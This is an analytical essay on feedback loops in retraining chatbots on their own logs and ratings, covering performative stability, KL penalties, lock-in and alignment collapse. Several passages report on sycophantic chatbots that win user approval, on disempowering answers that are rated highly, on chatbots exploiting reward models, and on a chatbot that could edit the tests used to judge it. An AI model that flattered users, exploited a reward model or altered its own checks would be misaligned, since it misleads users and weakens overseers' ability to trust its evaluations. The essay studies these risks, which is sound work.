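Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 50 percent of those with fast-growing tumours survive if treated and 30 percent if not. The hospital treats patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60 percent. The first model predicts 70 percent for slow-growing tumours and 50 percent for fast-growing ones, so the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival rate falls to 30 percent. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, because the gap between the groups has doubled. Retraining lowers the prediction for fast-growing tumours from 50 to 30 percent, and the new model is stable.

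The model is also performatively optimal under squared loss. Its loss for patients with fast-growing tumours is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while any forecast high enough to get them treated would have a loss of at least 0.26. The loss is lower without treatment because deaths are easier to predict when more of the patients die. No accuracy check would reveal that one in five of these patients had died within six months for lack of treatment.

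Optimal rules can also place a greater burden on people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work on firms that assume applicants will be perfectly rational in adjusting their features. These firms' rules impose the highest *social burden* of the optimal rules derived from a broad class of assumptions about behaviour. Social burden is roughly the effort or expense it takes qualified applicants to get accepted.

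Chatbot ratings similarly leave out some harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had above-average thumbs-up rates. In tests on synthetic prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

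Approval and harm are only correlated, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may really want to defer to a chatbot. Still, their examples show why a rating can miss the harm. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted, and many immediately regretted it ("I should have listened to my own intuition"). A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not reflect that regret. In another group of similar size, users had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot confirmed, and most still believed them. Asking those users later whether the conversation had helped would not have revealed the harm either.

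Experimental evidence also suggests that people choose chatbots for reasons other than useful advice. In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that their chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A single choice after short conversations is weak evidence about long-term use. But if sycophantic AI does make human interaction feel worse, as the paper's title states, no rating of the chatbot would include that harm, which could also make the chatbot more attractive by comparison.

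### When a stable chatbot would be a good one

Stability still has practical advantages. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a stable model's predictions fit the outcomes that follow from using it, not just past outcomes, and that the developer no longer has to keep updating the model as outcomes shift. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat stability mainly as a substitute for optimality, but note that it is easy to certify and can be reached by retraining alone. A chatbot that hardly changes between releases is also easier to oversee, since safety tests of one version remain informative about the next.

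Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions because it has not changed any outcomes. Similarly, a chatbot that has converged to a single dominant answer can be stable whether that answer is good or bad.

For a stable chatbot to be good, its ratings must be close to the highest achievable, and ratings must track benefit. Suppose ratings and benefit are measured on the same scale, and the stable chatbot's average rating is within g of the best that any permitted chatbot could get. Suppose also that every permitted chatbot's average rating is within e of its real benefit to users who have adapted to it. The stable chatbot's benefit is then within g + 2e of the best possible, because ratings may overstate its benefit by e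 and understate the most beneficial chatbot's by e. If g is 5 points and e is 10, the stable chatbot's benefit could still be 25 points below the best possible.

Low performative power keeps g small, but keeping e small is harder because ratings have to track benefit even for the chatbots that users like best. In the invented example, the agreeable chatbot has g = 0, but it is 20 points worse than the cautious one if benefit means correct answers.

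One remedy is to use a loss that measures benefit. Perdomo notes that a loss can express wider goals than accuracy, for example by being minus the outcome. But retraining cannot improve results on a goal that depends on the model only through people's reactions. If the hospital replaced prediction error with minus the survival rate and retrained on its records, every model would have the same loss on those records, so every model would be stable, including the harmful one. The hospital would have to compare survival under different treatment rules, ideally in a randomized trial. A chatbot developer could do the same by randomly assigning versions to users and checking weeks later whether the advice was right and whether people still stood by the messages they had sent.

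## How much one release changes the next logs and ratings

The three views first differ on sensitivity. The classical guarantee needs it to be low. The higher it is, the larger Hardt's penalty has to be, and the further a stable chatbot can fall short of the optimal one. Part of a chatbot's sensitivity doesn't depend on users, because training can turn a small change in ratings into a large change in answers.

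### Four steps from one set of ratings to the next

In a loop with a reward model, the ratings of one release affect those of the next through four steps:

1. The ratings change the reward model.
2. The reward model changes the chatbot.
3. The chatbot changes the answers in the log.
4. The answers change what users ask next and how they rate.

Each step acts on the change from the step before it, so the sensitivities multiply. If the four factors are at most 4, 2.5, 1 and 0.05, their product is at most 0.5, and any difference between two sets of ratings shrinks by at least half each round. A very large factor can be offset only by a very small one elsewhere, and if one factor has no upper limit, the calculation can't guarantee that differences shrink.

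The product is a worst case. For example, if a reward model changes its scores mainly for answers the chatbot almost never gives, little of the change reaches the log.

Wolf and colleagues apply the classical theorem to this loop in an appendix, treating the reward model as the deployed model. D(φ) is then the distribution of prompts and answers that results when a developer trains a chatbot against the reward model φ. A reward model is performatively stable if training a chatbot against it and then refitting it to that chatbot's answers leaves it unchanged. Such a reward model would still be accurate on the answers the chatbot had learned to give, so the chatbot would not be exploiting its mistakes.

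But they conclude that this map is generally not ε-sensitive, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence. The map includes a run of reinforcement learning, and a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different best chatbot. They argued this but did not measure it. The argument concerns only the second step, so it doesn't depend on users changing their minds. Their simulations used a fixed set of prompts and a fixed model as the judge.

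### Why near-ties make the chatbot jump

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that such jumps can happen. If no reward changes by more than a small amount, the highest total reward a chatbot can earn changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, but the answer that earns it can change abruptly. When two answers tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can make either of them the only best one. If the chatbot had been choosing evenly among m tied answers, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to the one that becomes best, which is half for two answers and 90 percent for ten.

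Suppose a reward model checks only whether an answer is correct, so a chatbot earns the same reward for answering in plain prose or as structured data. If structured data then gets even a tiny bonus, a chatbot that maximizes reward will use it every time. Ties in reward are common in language because there are many ways to word a correct answer. The average reward hardly changes when the chatbot switches formats, so a developer who watched only that average could miss the switch, even though the next log would look very different.

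Xu also tested this on a model with 72 billion parameters, trained with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly modifying the safety reward model, while keeping the training data the same, caused large shifts on several safety and human-values benchmarks. So did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. This suggests that step 2 can have a large factor, but we can't calculate the factor from this experiment because Xu doesn't report how much the reward changed. Some of the shifts may also be due to training noise, which Xu discusses as a separate source of variation between runs.

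An entropy bonus removes the jumps in theory. It rewards the chatbot for spreading its probability over several answers, and its weight α is known as the temperature. If no score changes by more than x, Xu's bound says that at most x/(2α) of the probability moves, when each whole answer counts as one choice. (The bound is looser if each token is a separate choice, because changes in the value of later tokens also affect earlier ones.)

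The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every answer the same probability. The same bound holds for any fixed reference model, with the KL weight k in place of α. So with a KL penalty, the map from scores to answers has a finite sensitivity, and the objection of Wolf and colleagues is then about how large that sensitivity is. At the weight they used, k = 0.0001, the bound allows all the probability to move to different answers once the scores change by 0.0002.

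### What the KL penalty does to a small change in ratings

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference model, and A scores 0.1 less than B after one round of ratings and 0.1 more after the next. After each round, the best chatbot gives A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/k)), where the gap is A's score minus B's.

| KL weight k | A's probability at a gap of −0.1 | At a gap of +0.1 | At a gap of +1 |
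|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap moves from −0.1 to +0.1 when the share of judges who prefer A rises from just 47.5 to 52.5 percent. If each round had 400 comparisons of these two answers, that share would change by 5 points or more between rounds by chance about one time in six. At k = 0.0001, a swing that large would be enough to replace one answer with the other completely. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which makes the jump smaller.

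Near an even split, one more percentage point of judges preferring A raises the gap by 0.04, which raises A's probability by 1/k percentage points. The first two steps of the loop therefore multiply a small difference by 1/k. The third step leaves it unchanged, because the answers in the log follow the chatbot's probabilities. The last step multiplies it by the feedback coefficient b, which here is the change in the share of users who prefer A per unit of change in how often the chatbot gives A. One full round thus multiplies small differences by b/k.

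Suppose users come to like what they are given, and b is 0.2, so that giving A 10 points more often wins over another 2 percent of users. At k = 1, any departure from the even split shrinks to a fifth of its size each round. At k = 0.1, it doubles. The growth stops when the chatbot gives one answer about 98 percent of the time, since that answer's probability then has little room left to rise. That answer can be A or B, depending on which was slightly ahead at the start. The developer's choice of k can therefore determine whether the same users lead to one stable chatbot or either of two possible ones.

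Reusing old ratings, as Meta does, reduces the immediate effect of a change in the newest ones. If there have been nine earlier rounds of equal size, a 5-point change in the newest ratings moves the pooled share by only half a point. But if users have changed permanently, the pooled share will gradually approach the full 5-point change as new rounds are added.

A heavier penalty can make the chatbot give worse answers more often, as the last column of the table shows. If a lead of 1 reflects a real difference in quality, the chatbot would still give the worse answer 27 percent of the time at k = 1. The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. If that model gives the right answer only 10 percent of the time, and the right answer leads by 1, training at k = 1 raises its share to just 23 percent, whereas at k = 0.1 it would rise to nearly 100 percent. Xu adds that a chatbot that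 spreads its probability widely is less decisive, and may give subtly false answers more often if the reward model does not score them low enough.

An intermediate weight can work if real differences in score are much larger than accidental ones. At k = 0.3, changing A's lead from −0.1 to +0.1 raises its probability from 42 to 58 percent, while a lead of 1 gives it 97 percent. No weight can separate a real lead of 0.1 from an accidental one of the same size.

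### How a developer could measure the response

The constant ε is a maximum over all pairs of models, so no finite number of deployments can establish it. A developer can still estimate the feedback near the current model. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, give a method for this. They estimate how much the next model moves when the current one changes slightly, which is the slope of the retraining map G:

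slope of G at θ = −H⁻¹ × average of [∇ℓ(z; G(θ)) × ∇ log p(z; θ)ᵀ]

H is the average curvature of the loss at the next model, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss there. p(z; θ) is the probability of the record z when θ is deployed, so ∇ log p gives the relative change in that probability as each parameter increases. Gao and colleagues call ∇ log p the distributional score. The formula is a local counterpart of ρ = εβ/γ, in which H replaces γ and the other average replaces εβ.

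The developer can estimate the curvature and the gradients from ordinary logs, but usually doesn't know the distributional score. To estimate it, the developer deploys the current model and, for each parameter, a copy with that parameter raised by a small amount η, then fits a formula for the score to the differences between the resulting datasets. This is called score matching. If η is too large, the comparison misses how the response changes between the two parameter values, and if it is too small, sampling noise hides the difference. In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, Gao and colleagues used an η of 0.01 and 100,000 extra records from each of two versions of a one-parameter model. The typical error in the estimated slope was 0.03, and the true slope was 0.57.

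A developer cannot run one extra deployment per parameter for a network with billions of parameters. But a chatbot's developer can calculate part of the distributional score, namely how the probability of each answer changes with θ, from the network itself. Experiments are then needed only to measure how users' prompts and reactions change. A developer could also vary a few settings, such as the KL weight or the weight of one reward, and measure the response only to those. Hardt's two-step decoding needs only three successive models, but it assumes that feedback is linear and equally strong everywhere.

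Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment with no users and a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that stayed unchanged throughout. A small program with five parameters, the router, assigned each question to the model's fast or slow mode. The questions came from a fixed pool of 8,572 maths problems and 10,682 commonsense questions. In slow mode, the model reasoned before answering a maths problem, and its answer to a commonsense question was decided by a vote among five direct answers.

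For each question, the router chose a mode five times, and Gao and colleagues drew a stored answer for each choice. An answer's value was 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, minus 0.1 per thousand tokens. The mode of the best answer became the training label, and the label counted for more when that mode won by a wide margin. The router influenced its own training data, since a mode it rarely chose had fewer chances to win. Each round used 10,000 questions, and they repeated the experiment 10,000 times.

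| Setting | Measured feedback near the stable point | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated lending, weak response | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Simulated lending, strong response | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| School support, simulated from student data | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Language-model routing | 0.066 | 0.85 |

The routing experiment's worst-case bound of 0.85 guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the distance to the stable router only after 44 rounds. At the measured strength of 0.066, three rounds are enough once the router is close to the stable one. A worst-case bound can therefore make a loop look much more sensitive than it is near its stable point, although in the second lending market the bound and the measured strength are almost equal.

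The stable router chose the slow mode 53 percent of the time, up from 50 percent at the start, and the average value of an answer rose from 0.483 to 0.500. Even with feedback this weak, a 95 percent confidence region calculated after a single round contained the stable router in only 85 percent of the repetitions.

The low figure of 0.066 is weak evidence about chatbots. A penalty kept the router's parameters small, each mode had at least a 10 percent chance of being chosen, and a fixed formula judged the answers, so nobody's habits could change. Gao and colleagues also knew the router's probabilities, so they calculated the distributional score exactly. They tested the extra deployments and score matching only in the lending simulations.

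### What is known about real releases

No developer appears to have published a before-and-after estimate of how much a chatbot release changed its users' prompts and ratings, but there is evidence about individual steps in that process.

A new version can change answers abruptly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how live chatbots answered the same political questions every day for 30 days. On 27 September, Mistral switched its chatbot to a new product version, which users saw mainly as a renamed option. The chatbot's judgements immediately became more cautious. On five of the eight quantities measured, the range of daily values after the switch did not overlap the range before it. This is direct evidence about step 3, but because the questions were fixed, it does not show how users responded to the new version.

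Users seem to change more slowly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 people in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. People settled on their own ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations and then largely kept to them. But those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment again. They had chosen to switch, so their reasons for switching may partly explain the change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also finds that users' behaviour is persistent. Based on a comparison with Bing Copilot logs, it warns that WildChat's users may not be typical.

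Prompts do drift over longer periods, though studies differ on the direction. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving it implicit. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) instead describes later prompts as longer and more specific, based on a reading of 30 pairs of prompts from different periods. Both could be true, since a prompt can set detailed formatting rules and still leave the main request implicit. Neither result isolates the effect of a single release, because many versions came out between the periods compared and chatbot users changed too.

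The response may also vary between releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) finds that Reddit reactions to major releases differed widely between companies and occasions. Reddit posts are a poor guide to ordinary users' ratings, but the finding is a reason to doubt that one number would describe the response to every release.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after estimate. It examines three dates on which the WildChat site switched to an updated version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and measures the diversity of the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. It looks for a sudden bend in the trend on the date of each switch, assuming that other influences change gradually. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downwards at all three dates. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the updates. Among the most active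 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The paper presents this as early evidence and does not settle what caused the drops. Even if the updates caused them, the result shows only the direction of one change in prompts. Estimating a sensitivity would also require measuring how much each update changed the chatbot. The data also contain no ratings.

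The paper also points out that AI companies could run randomized trials on their own chatbots. A short trial before launch, like those OpenAI already runs, shows how people with existing habits rate new answers. To measure how those habits change, a company could keep two randomly chosen groups on different versions for several weeks, then ask both to rate the same answers. Any difference in the ratings would come from what users had become used to. The trial would still miss changes that spread from person to person, such as shared advice on writing prompts, so it would probably underestimate the effect of a full release.

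## Whether ratings contain a signal the model cannot move

Even measuring exactly how far a release moves the next ratings would not show whether retraining leads to a useful chatbot. Hardt's penalty can counteract strong feedback, but retraining still needs a stable signal to converge to. For a chatbot, that signal would be a part of the ratings that no release can move.

Researchers outside the companies can't look for this signal in real logs, so they simulate users and have to assume how those users behave. Some assume that people's judgement never changes. Others assume that tastes drift towards what the model produces, or that tastes stay the same but dissatisfied people stop taking part.

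### A judge who never changes

In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. The chatbot had 410 million parameters, and its reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each of four rounds, the chatbot wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the judge picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the chatbot against it for 6,000 steps. They compared the reward model's scores with the judge's on 2,000 unseen instructions. They used eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

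When a chatbot exploits its reward model, it gets high scores from that model for answers that the judge rates poorly. The gap between the two scores shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the judge's preferences on the chatbot's own answers. In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the chatbot was more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. At that distance, a typical answer is about e²⁰⁰ times more likely under the new chatbot than under the old one. By the fourth round, the judge's average score stayed positive even at that distance, if each round had restarted from the original chatbot. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still had a small gap after the fourth.

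| Design choice | Most robust option | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Those from all rounds so far | The latest round alone, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Which reward models to use | The latest one, trained on all comparisons | Averaging several models' scores or weights brought no clear gain at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, averaging scores or taking the lowest came close |
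| Where the chatbot starts each round | The original version | Continuing from the latest version left the judge's average at or below zero in rounds three and four, while blending old and new versions improved steadily but did not rescue the worst runs |

So retraining can repair a reward model if the judge stays the same. But no chatbot in this experiment could have changed the judge, which would score any answer the same in round four as in round one. The experiment therefore assumes a stable signal and tests how well retraining recovers it.

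*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that recovery can fail even when the judge is fixed and accurate. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as given, but a change in the chatbot's answers will change the next reward model.

Suppose an answer of y hundred words is worth 2y − y² to users. The best length is then 100 words, worth 1, while an answer of 200 words is worth 0, the same as an empty one. The judges report these values correctly, but the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a constant c. If the chatbot's answers are all about 100 words long, the best fit is c = 1, which gives longer answers higher scores. At 150 words, the true value has dropped to 0.75 and the best fit to c = 0.5, so longer answers still score higher. A chatbot that changes in small steps therefore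 keeps growing wordier until it reaches 200 words, where c = 0 and its answers are worthless.

The fitted constant is c = 2 − y, and the chatbot follows this slope. The slope omits the effect of the length of its answers on the next c, which contributes −y. The full slope is therefore 2 − 2y, which is zero at 100 words, the right place to stop.

Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse. In small neural networks, they found it most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. This fits with the better results Wolf and colleagues got from larger reward models. To prevent collapse, Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term to the chatbot's objective. This worked in their experiments, including one with the language model Llama-3.2-1B.

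### Tastes that follow the model

Early theory on models trained on their own selected outputs also assumed that users' tastes stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied image generators retrained on the pictures that users pick. They proved that the expected reward rises to the highest reward found among the original model's outputs, while differences in reward between outputs vanish. If users choose from many candidates, t rounds of retraining have the same result as one run of reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 1/t, so each further round has the effect of weakening the KL penalty. This happens even though the developer never explicitly optimizes a reward.

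With fixed tastes, the model at least moves towards what users want. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the tastes move too. Each round of their model has three steps:

1. The generator produces several candidates and a user picks one. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(sharpness × reward), where the reward, between −1 and 1, measures how well the candidate's features match the user's tastes.
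2. The developer trains the next generator on the picked candidates, mixed with reference data that stay the same from round to round.
3. Users' tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new generator's output.

Take two answers, A and B, and hold tastes still at first. Let A's reward be 0.5 higher, let the sharpness be 1, and let users choose from many candidates. Selection then multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.5), or 1.65, in every round. (If users saw only two candidates at a time, A's share would rise from 55 to 61 percent in the first round instead of 67.)

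| Round | A's share, training only on picked answers | A's share, half of the data an even reference mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 2 | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 85% | 61% |
| 4 | 90% | 61% |
| 5 | 94% | 61% |

Now suppose tastes drift. If A and B have no features in common, the reward gap moves towards A's share minus B's share. Suppose users start out indifferent, the model happens to answer A 55 percent of the time, and the gap moves halfway to that difference each round. With no reference data, A's share is 66 percent after five rounds and 95 percent after ten. If the model had started at 45 percent, B would have taken over in the same way. The winner's lead in the ratings would grow only because that answer happened to be ahead at the start.

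Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They prove that, without reference data, any single answer can be an equilibrium in which the model gives only that answer and users have come to like it. Their convergence proof covers only starting points near such an equilibrium. For two answers with no common features, the proof requires the leading one to start with more than 87.5 percent, although the example shows that a much smaller lead can be enough for lock-in.

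If reference data make up enough of each round, the joint update of model and tastes is a contraction, so every starting point leads to the same equilibrium. The proof uses worst-case bounds that grow exponentially with sharpness. At a sharpness of 1, the guarantee holds only if picked answers make up no more than about 0.3 percent of the data, far below the 50 percent in the table. Solving the two-answer example directly gives a much looser limit. With an even reference mix, there is a single equilibrium as long as the picked share is below 2/(2 + sharpness), which is two-thirds at a sharpness of 1 and 29 percent at a sharpness of 5.

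But that equilibrium is at 50 percent, not 61. If tastes start with the gap of 0.5 and move a tenth of the way each round, A's share peaks just below 60 percent in the third round and then falls, coming within a point of 50 after roughly fifty rounds. The users' original liking for A doesn't affect the equilibrium, because people in this model have no lasting tastes of their own. The reference data are the only stable signal, so whoever chooses them decides where the share settles. If part of people's taste for A never changed, the share would settle between 50 and 61 percent.

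Wei and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator made 10,000 pictures, and simulated users with a sharpness of 5 selected 5,000 of them. When the users initially liked aeroplanes and there was no reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to over 95 percent. When they initially liked cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. With half reference data, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 percent, and with 90 percent reference data, the classes stayed nearly even whichever class the users initially liked. With a second type of generator, the share of aeroplanes rose more slowly, reaching 58 to 59 percent after ten rounds in each of three runs.

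They repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, which wrote news items on four topics. Without reference data, sports passed 90 percent of the output within ten rounds, and with different initial tastes, science and technology took over. As before, mixing in reference data prevented this, but the topics' shares fluctuated instead of settling smoothly. The theory assumes that a retrained model reproduces its training mix exactly, but GPT-2's output was uneven even when it trained only on an even mix of topics.

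We can learn less about changing tastes from these runs than the title suggests, because tastes moved by only 1 percent per round. After 20 rounds, more than four-fifths of the weight was still on the original taste. The experiments mostly confirm that selection amplifies a nearly fixed preference. In a run where tastes moved by 30 percent per round, lock-in was slower because users first adapted to output that was still varied. Reference data has a stabilizing effect well outside the range the proof covers. At a sharpness of 5, the proof applies only if picked pictures make up no more than about one ten-billionth of the data.

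A developer can also design the reference data. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 percent of the output. When an even reference mix made up half the data, these classes ended at 6 to 8 percent. A mix weighted towards them kept them at 8 to 11 percent while making up only a third of the data. For a chatbot, the developer would first have to decide which kinds of answer should be protected, and users' ratings could not settle that if the ratings shift with the model.

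### People who stop taking part

Average ratings can change even if nobody's tastes do. Suppose 60 percent of users always prefer one style and 40 percent always prefer another. If the chatbot serves the minority badly and their share of the ratings falls to 22 percent, support for the majority style in the ratings rises from 60 to 78 percent.

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated such a loss with language models trained on their own answers. In one task, the models continued news articles, with left-leaning articles as the disadvantaged group. The share of these articles in the 5,000 training prompts fell from 40 to 22 percent over three rounds. After each round, the model continued 1,000 articles, half from each side, and a classifier labeled the political leaning of each continuation.

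| Model and training data | Right-leaning at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, further training of the latest version on its own text | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| The same, on real articles | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, restarting from the base model each round, on its own text | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| The same, on real articles | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2 7B on its own text, left-leaning share falling | 58.0% | 74.0% |
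| The same, left-leaning share constant, new prompts each round | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| The same, left-leaning share constant, prompts reused | 58.0% | 70.6% |

When Llama 3.1 continued from its latest version, the right-leaning share rose by 15.5 points on generated text and 3.9 on real articles, so generated text accounted for most of the increase. When it restarted from the base model, the rises were 9.0 and 5.0 points, so generated text accounted for less than half. The Llama 2 results suggest that falling participation added little, since bias grew just as much when the left-leaning share stayed constant and the prompts were new. An earlier study, *Bias Amplification* (2025), also found that right-leaning bias grew during repeated self-training, even with measures that limited the general decline in quality.

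The left-leaning share also fell on a preset schedule, whatever the model did, so the experiment doesn't test whether poor service drives people away or whether their departure makes the service even worse. Wang and colleagues say they used a controlled setting because they had no access to preference data from real products.

The training method also matters. When they used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and chose the pairs by fluency alone, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1 to 61.3 percent in the version with falling participation. In a maths task with easy and hard problems as the two groups, the accuracy gap between them narrowed, but overall accuracy also fell, so a narrower gap does not by itself show that the signal is good.

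To limit the bias, they generate several answers to each prompt, with extra attempts for the disadvantaged group, and keep the ones that score best. The number of examples for that group is three-quarters of the number of advantaged prompts. When the group's share of the prompts has fallen to 22 percent, it therefore supplies 58.5 percent of the training examples. This method limited the bias better than the four alternatives they tried on the news task, and came second to keeping all old data on a creative writing task.

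The score depends partly on fluency, but mostly on whether the text resembles the article's real continuation. The remedy therefore adds a signal the model cannot move, which is what a journalist wrote. A chatbot's log contains no such text.

A chatbot developer could instead reweight the ratings. In the example with two styles, counting each minority rating 1.82 times and each majority rating 0.77 times restores the original 60 to 40 split. To do this, the developer must know which group each rater belongs to and what the original shares were. The method also assumes that the people who stayed rate like those who left, which is doubtful if the least satisfied leave first. It fails once a group has left completely, because there are no ratings from that group to reweight.

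### Expert labels, checkable tasks and later outcomes

Since the model can change both users' tastes and their participation, a developer might turn to expert judgements as the most direct substitute. Experts can follow written criteria, and the developer can pay them to stay whether or not they like the chatbot. But experts also read and write with AI. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topics they wrote about, and there is no reason to think experts are immune.

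Experts who use a chatbot to help with labelling link their ratings to the model more directly. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that six language models all tended to favour their own output when evaluating it. Letting a model revise its answers using its own feedback made the text more fluent but increased this bias. Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias, so a chatbot's help does least harm when the experts also check the answers independently.

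Collections of human-written text can serve as reference data, but they may contain unlabelled AI output. In the two-answer example with drifting tastes, suppose half the data is meant to be reference text, but 40 percent of that text is the current model's picked answers. The true share of picked answers is then 70 percent, above the two-thirds limit. The model ends up giving A either 65 or 35 percent of the time, depending on where it started, instead of returning to an even split.

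There may also be too little real reference data to counteract deliberate manipulation. In Wei and Zhang's *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers selected pictures to steer an image generator away from what its users wanted. Adding real pictures moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number were not enough to defend against the attack.

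On tasks such as writing code that has to pass tests or solving puzzles with a known solution, a program can decide whether an answer is right, and a chatbot cannot change the program's standard for a right answer. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, studied a model trained on its own output using logical expressions, whose correctness a computer can verify. The answers remained correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. A check protects only the qualities it measures, and this one did not measure variety, just as a check on a chatbot's answers would not measure tact or good judgement.

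Even when a chatbot can't affect how its answers are checked, it can affect which tasks people bring to it. If people stop bringing hard problems to a chatbot that fails at them, its pass rate rises with no improvement in skill. Developers can prevent this by using a fixed set of tasks, but then they learn nothing about new kinds of request. They also have to keep the chatbot from writing or editing the tests, since it could then influence the standard used to judge its answers.

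Later outcomes, such as whether a repair held, cover more of what matters to people and are harder to fake than an immediate thumbs-up, but the chatbot's advice can help cause them. In the hospital example, the prediction that a patient would die came true more often because the hospital acted on it. If a chatbot warns a user against applying for a job, there will rarely be evidence that the application would have succeeded. A randomized trial of different versions could measure the chatbot's effect, but some people drop out of follow-up surveys, and those who still use the chatbot are probably the easiest to reach.

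Stored answers offer a partial check on human labels. A developer can keep a few hundred old answers out of training and have experts relabel them after each release without seeing the earlier labels. If the labels change, the standard has changed, though the cause could be the chatbot, new staff or new instructions. Unchanged labels suggest that the experts still judge those answers the same way, but the developer still doesn't know how they would judge a kind of answer that no earlier version gave.

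## Oscillation and runaway in deployed systems

A signal that the model cannot move gives retraining something to settle on, but if the feedback is strong enough and nothing restrains it, the loop never gets there. How it fails depends on the feedback coefficient b, which in a linear loop multiplies the model's distance x from the fixed point each round:

x′ = bx

The table starts at a distance of 1.

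| b | Distance after rounds 1 to 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | Settles |
| −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06, −0.03 | Settles while alternating |
| −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | Cycles |
| −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.38, 5.06, −7.59 | Swings ever wider |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 2.25, 3.38, 5.06, 7.59 | Runs away |

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a loop self-fulfilling if predictions bring about more of the predicted outcome, and self-negating if people's reactions to the predictions prevent that outcome. A hospital creates a self-negating loop when it gives extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, because the care keeps some of them from coming back. In the linear model, b is positive for self-fulfilling loops and negative for self-negating ones.

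Both signs are plausible for a chatbot, though the mechanisms here are only illustrations. Let x be how much warmer the chatbot's tone is than the tone at which it would stop changing. Users who are used to compliments might give plain answers fewer thumbs-up, which would lead the next version to pay more compliments. If each extra point of warmth leads to half a point in the next version, the tone settles, but if it leads to 1.5 points, the tone runs away, moving further from the resting point with each version.

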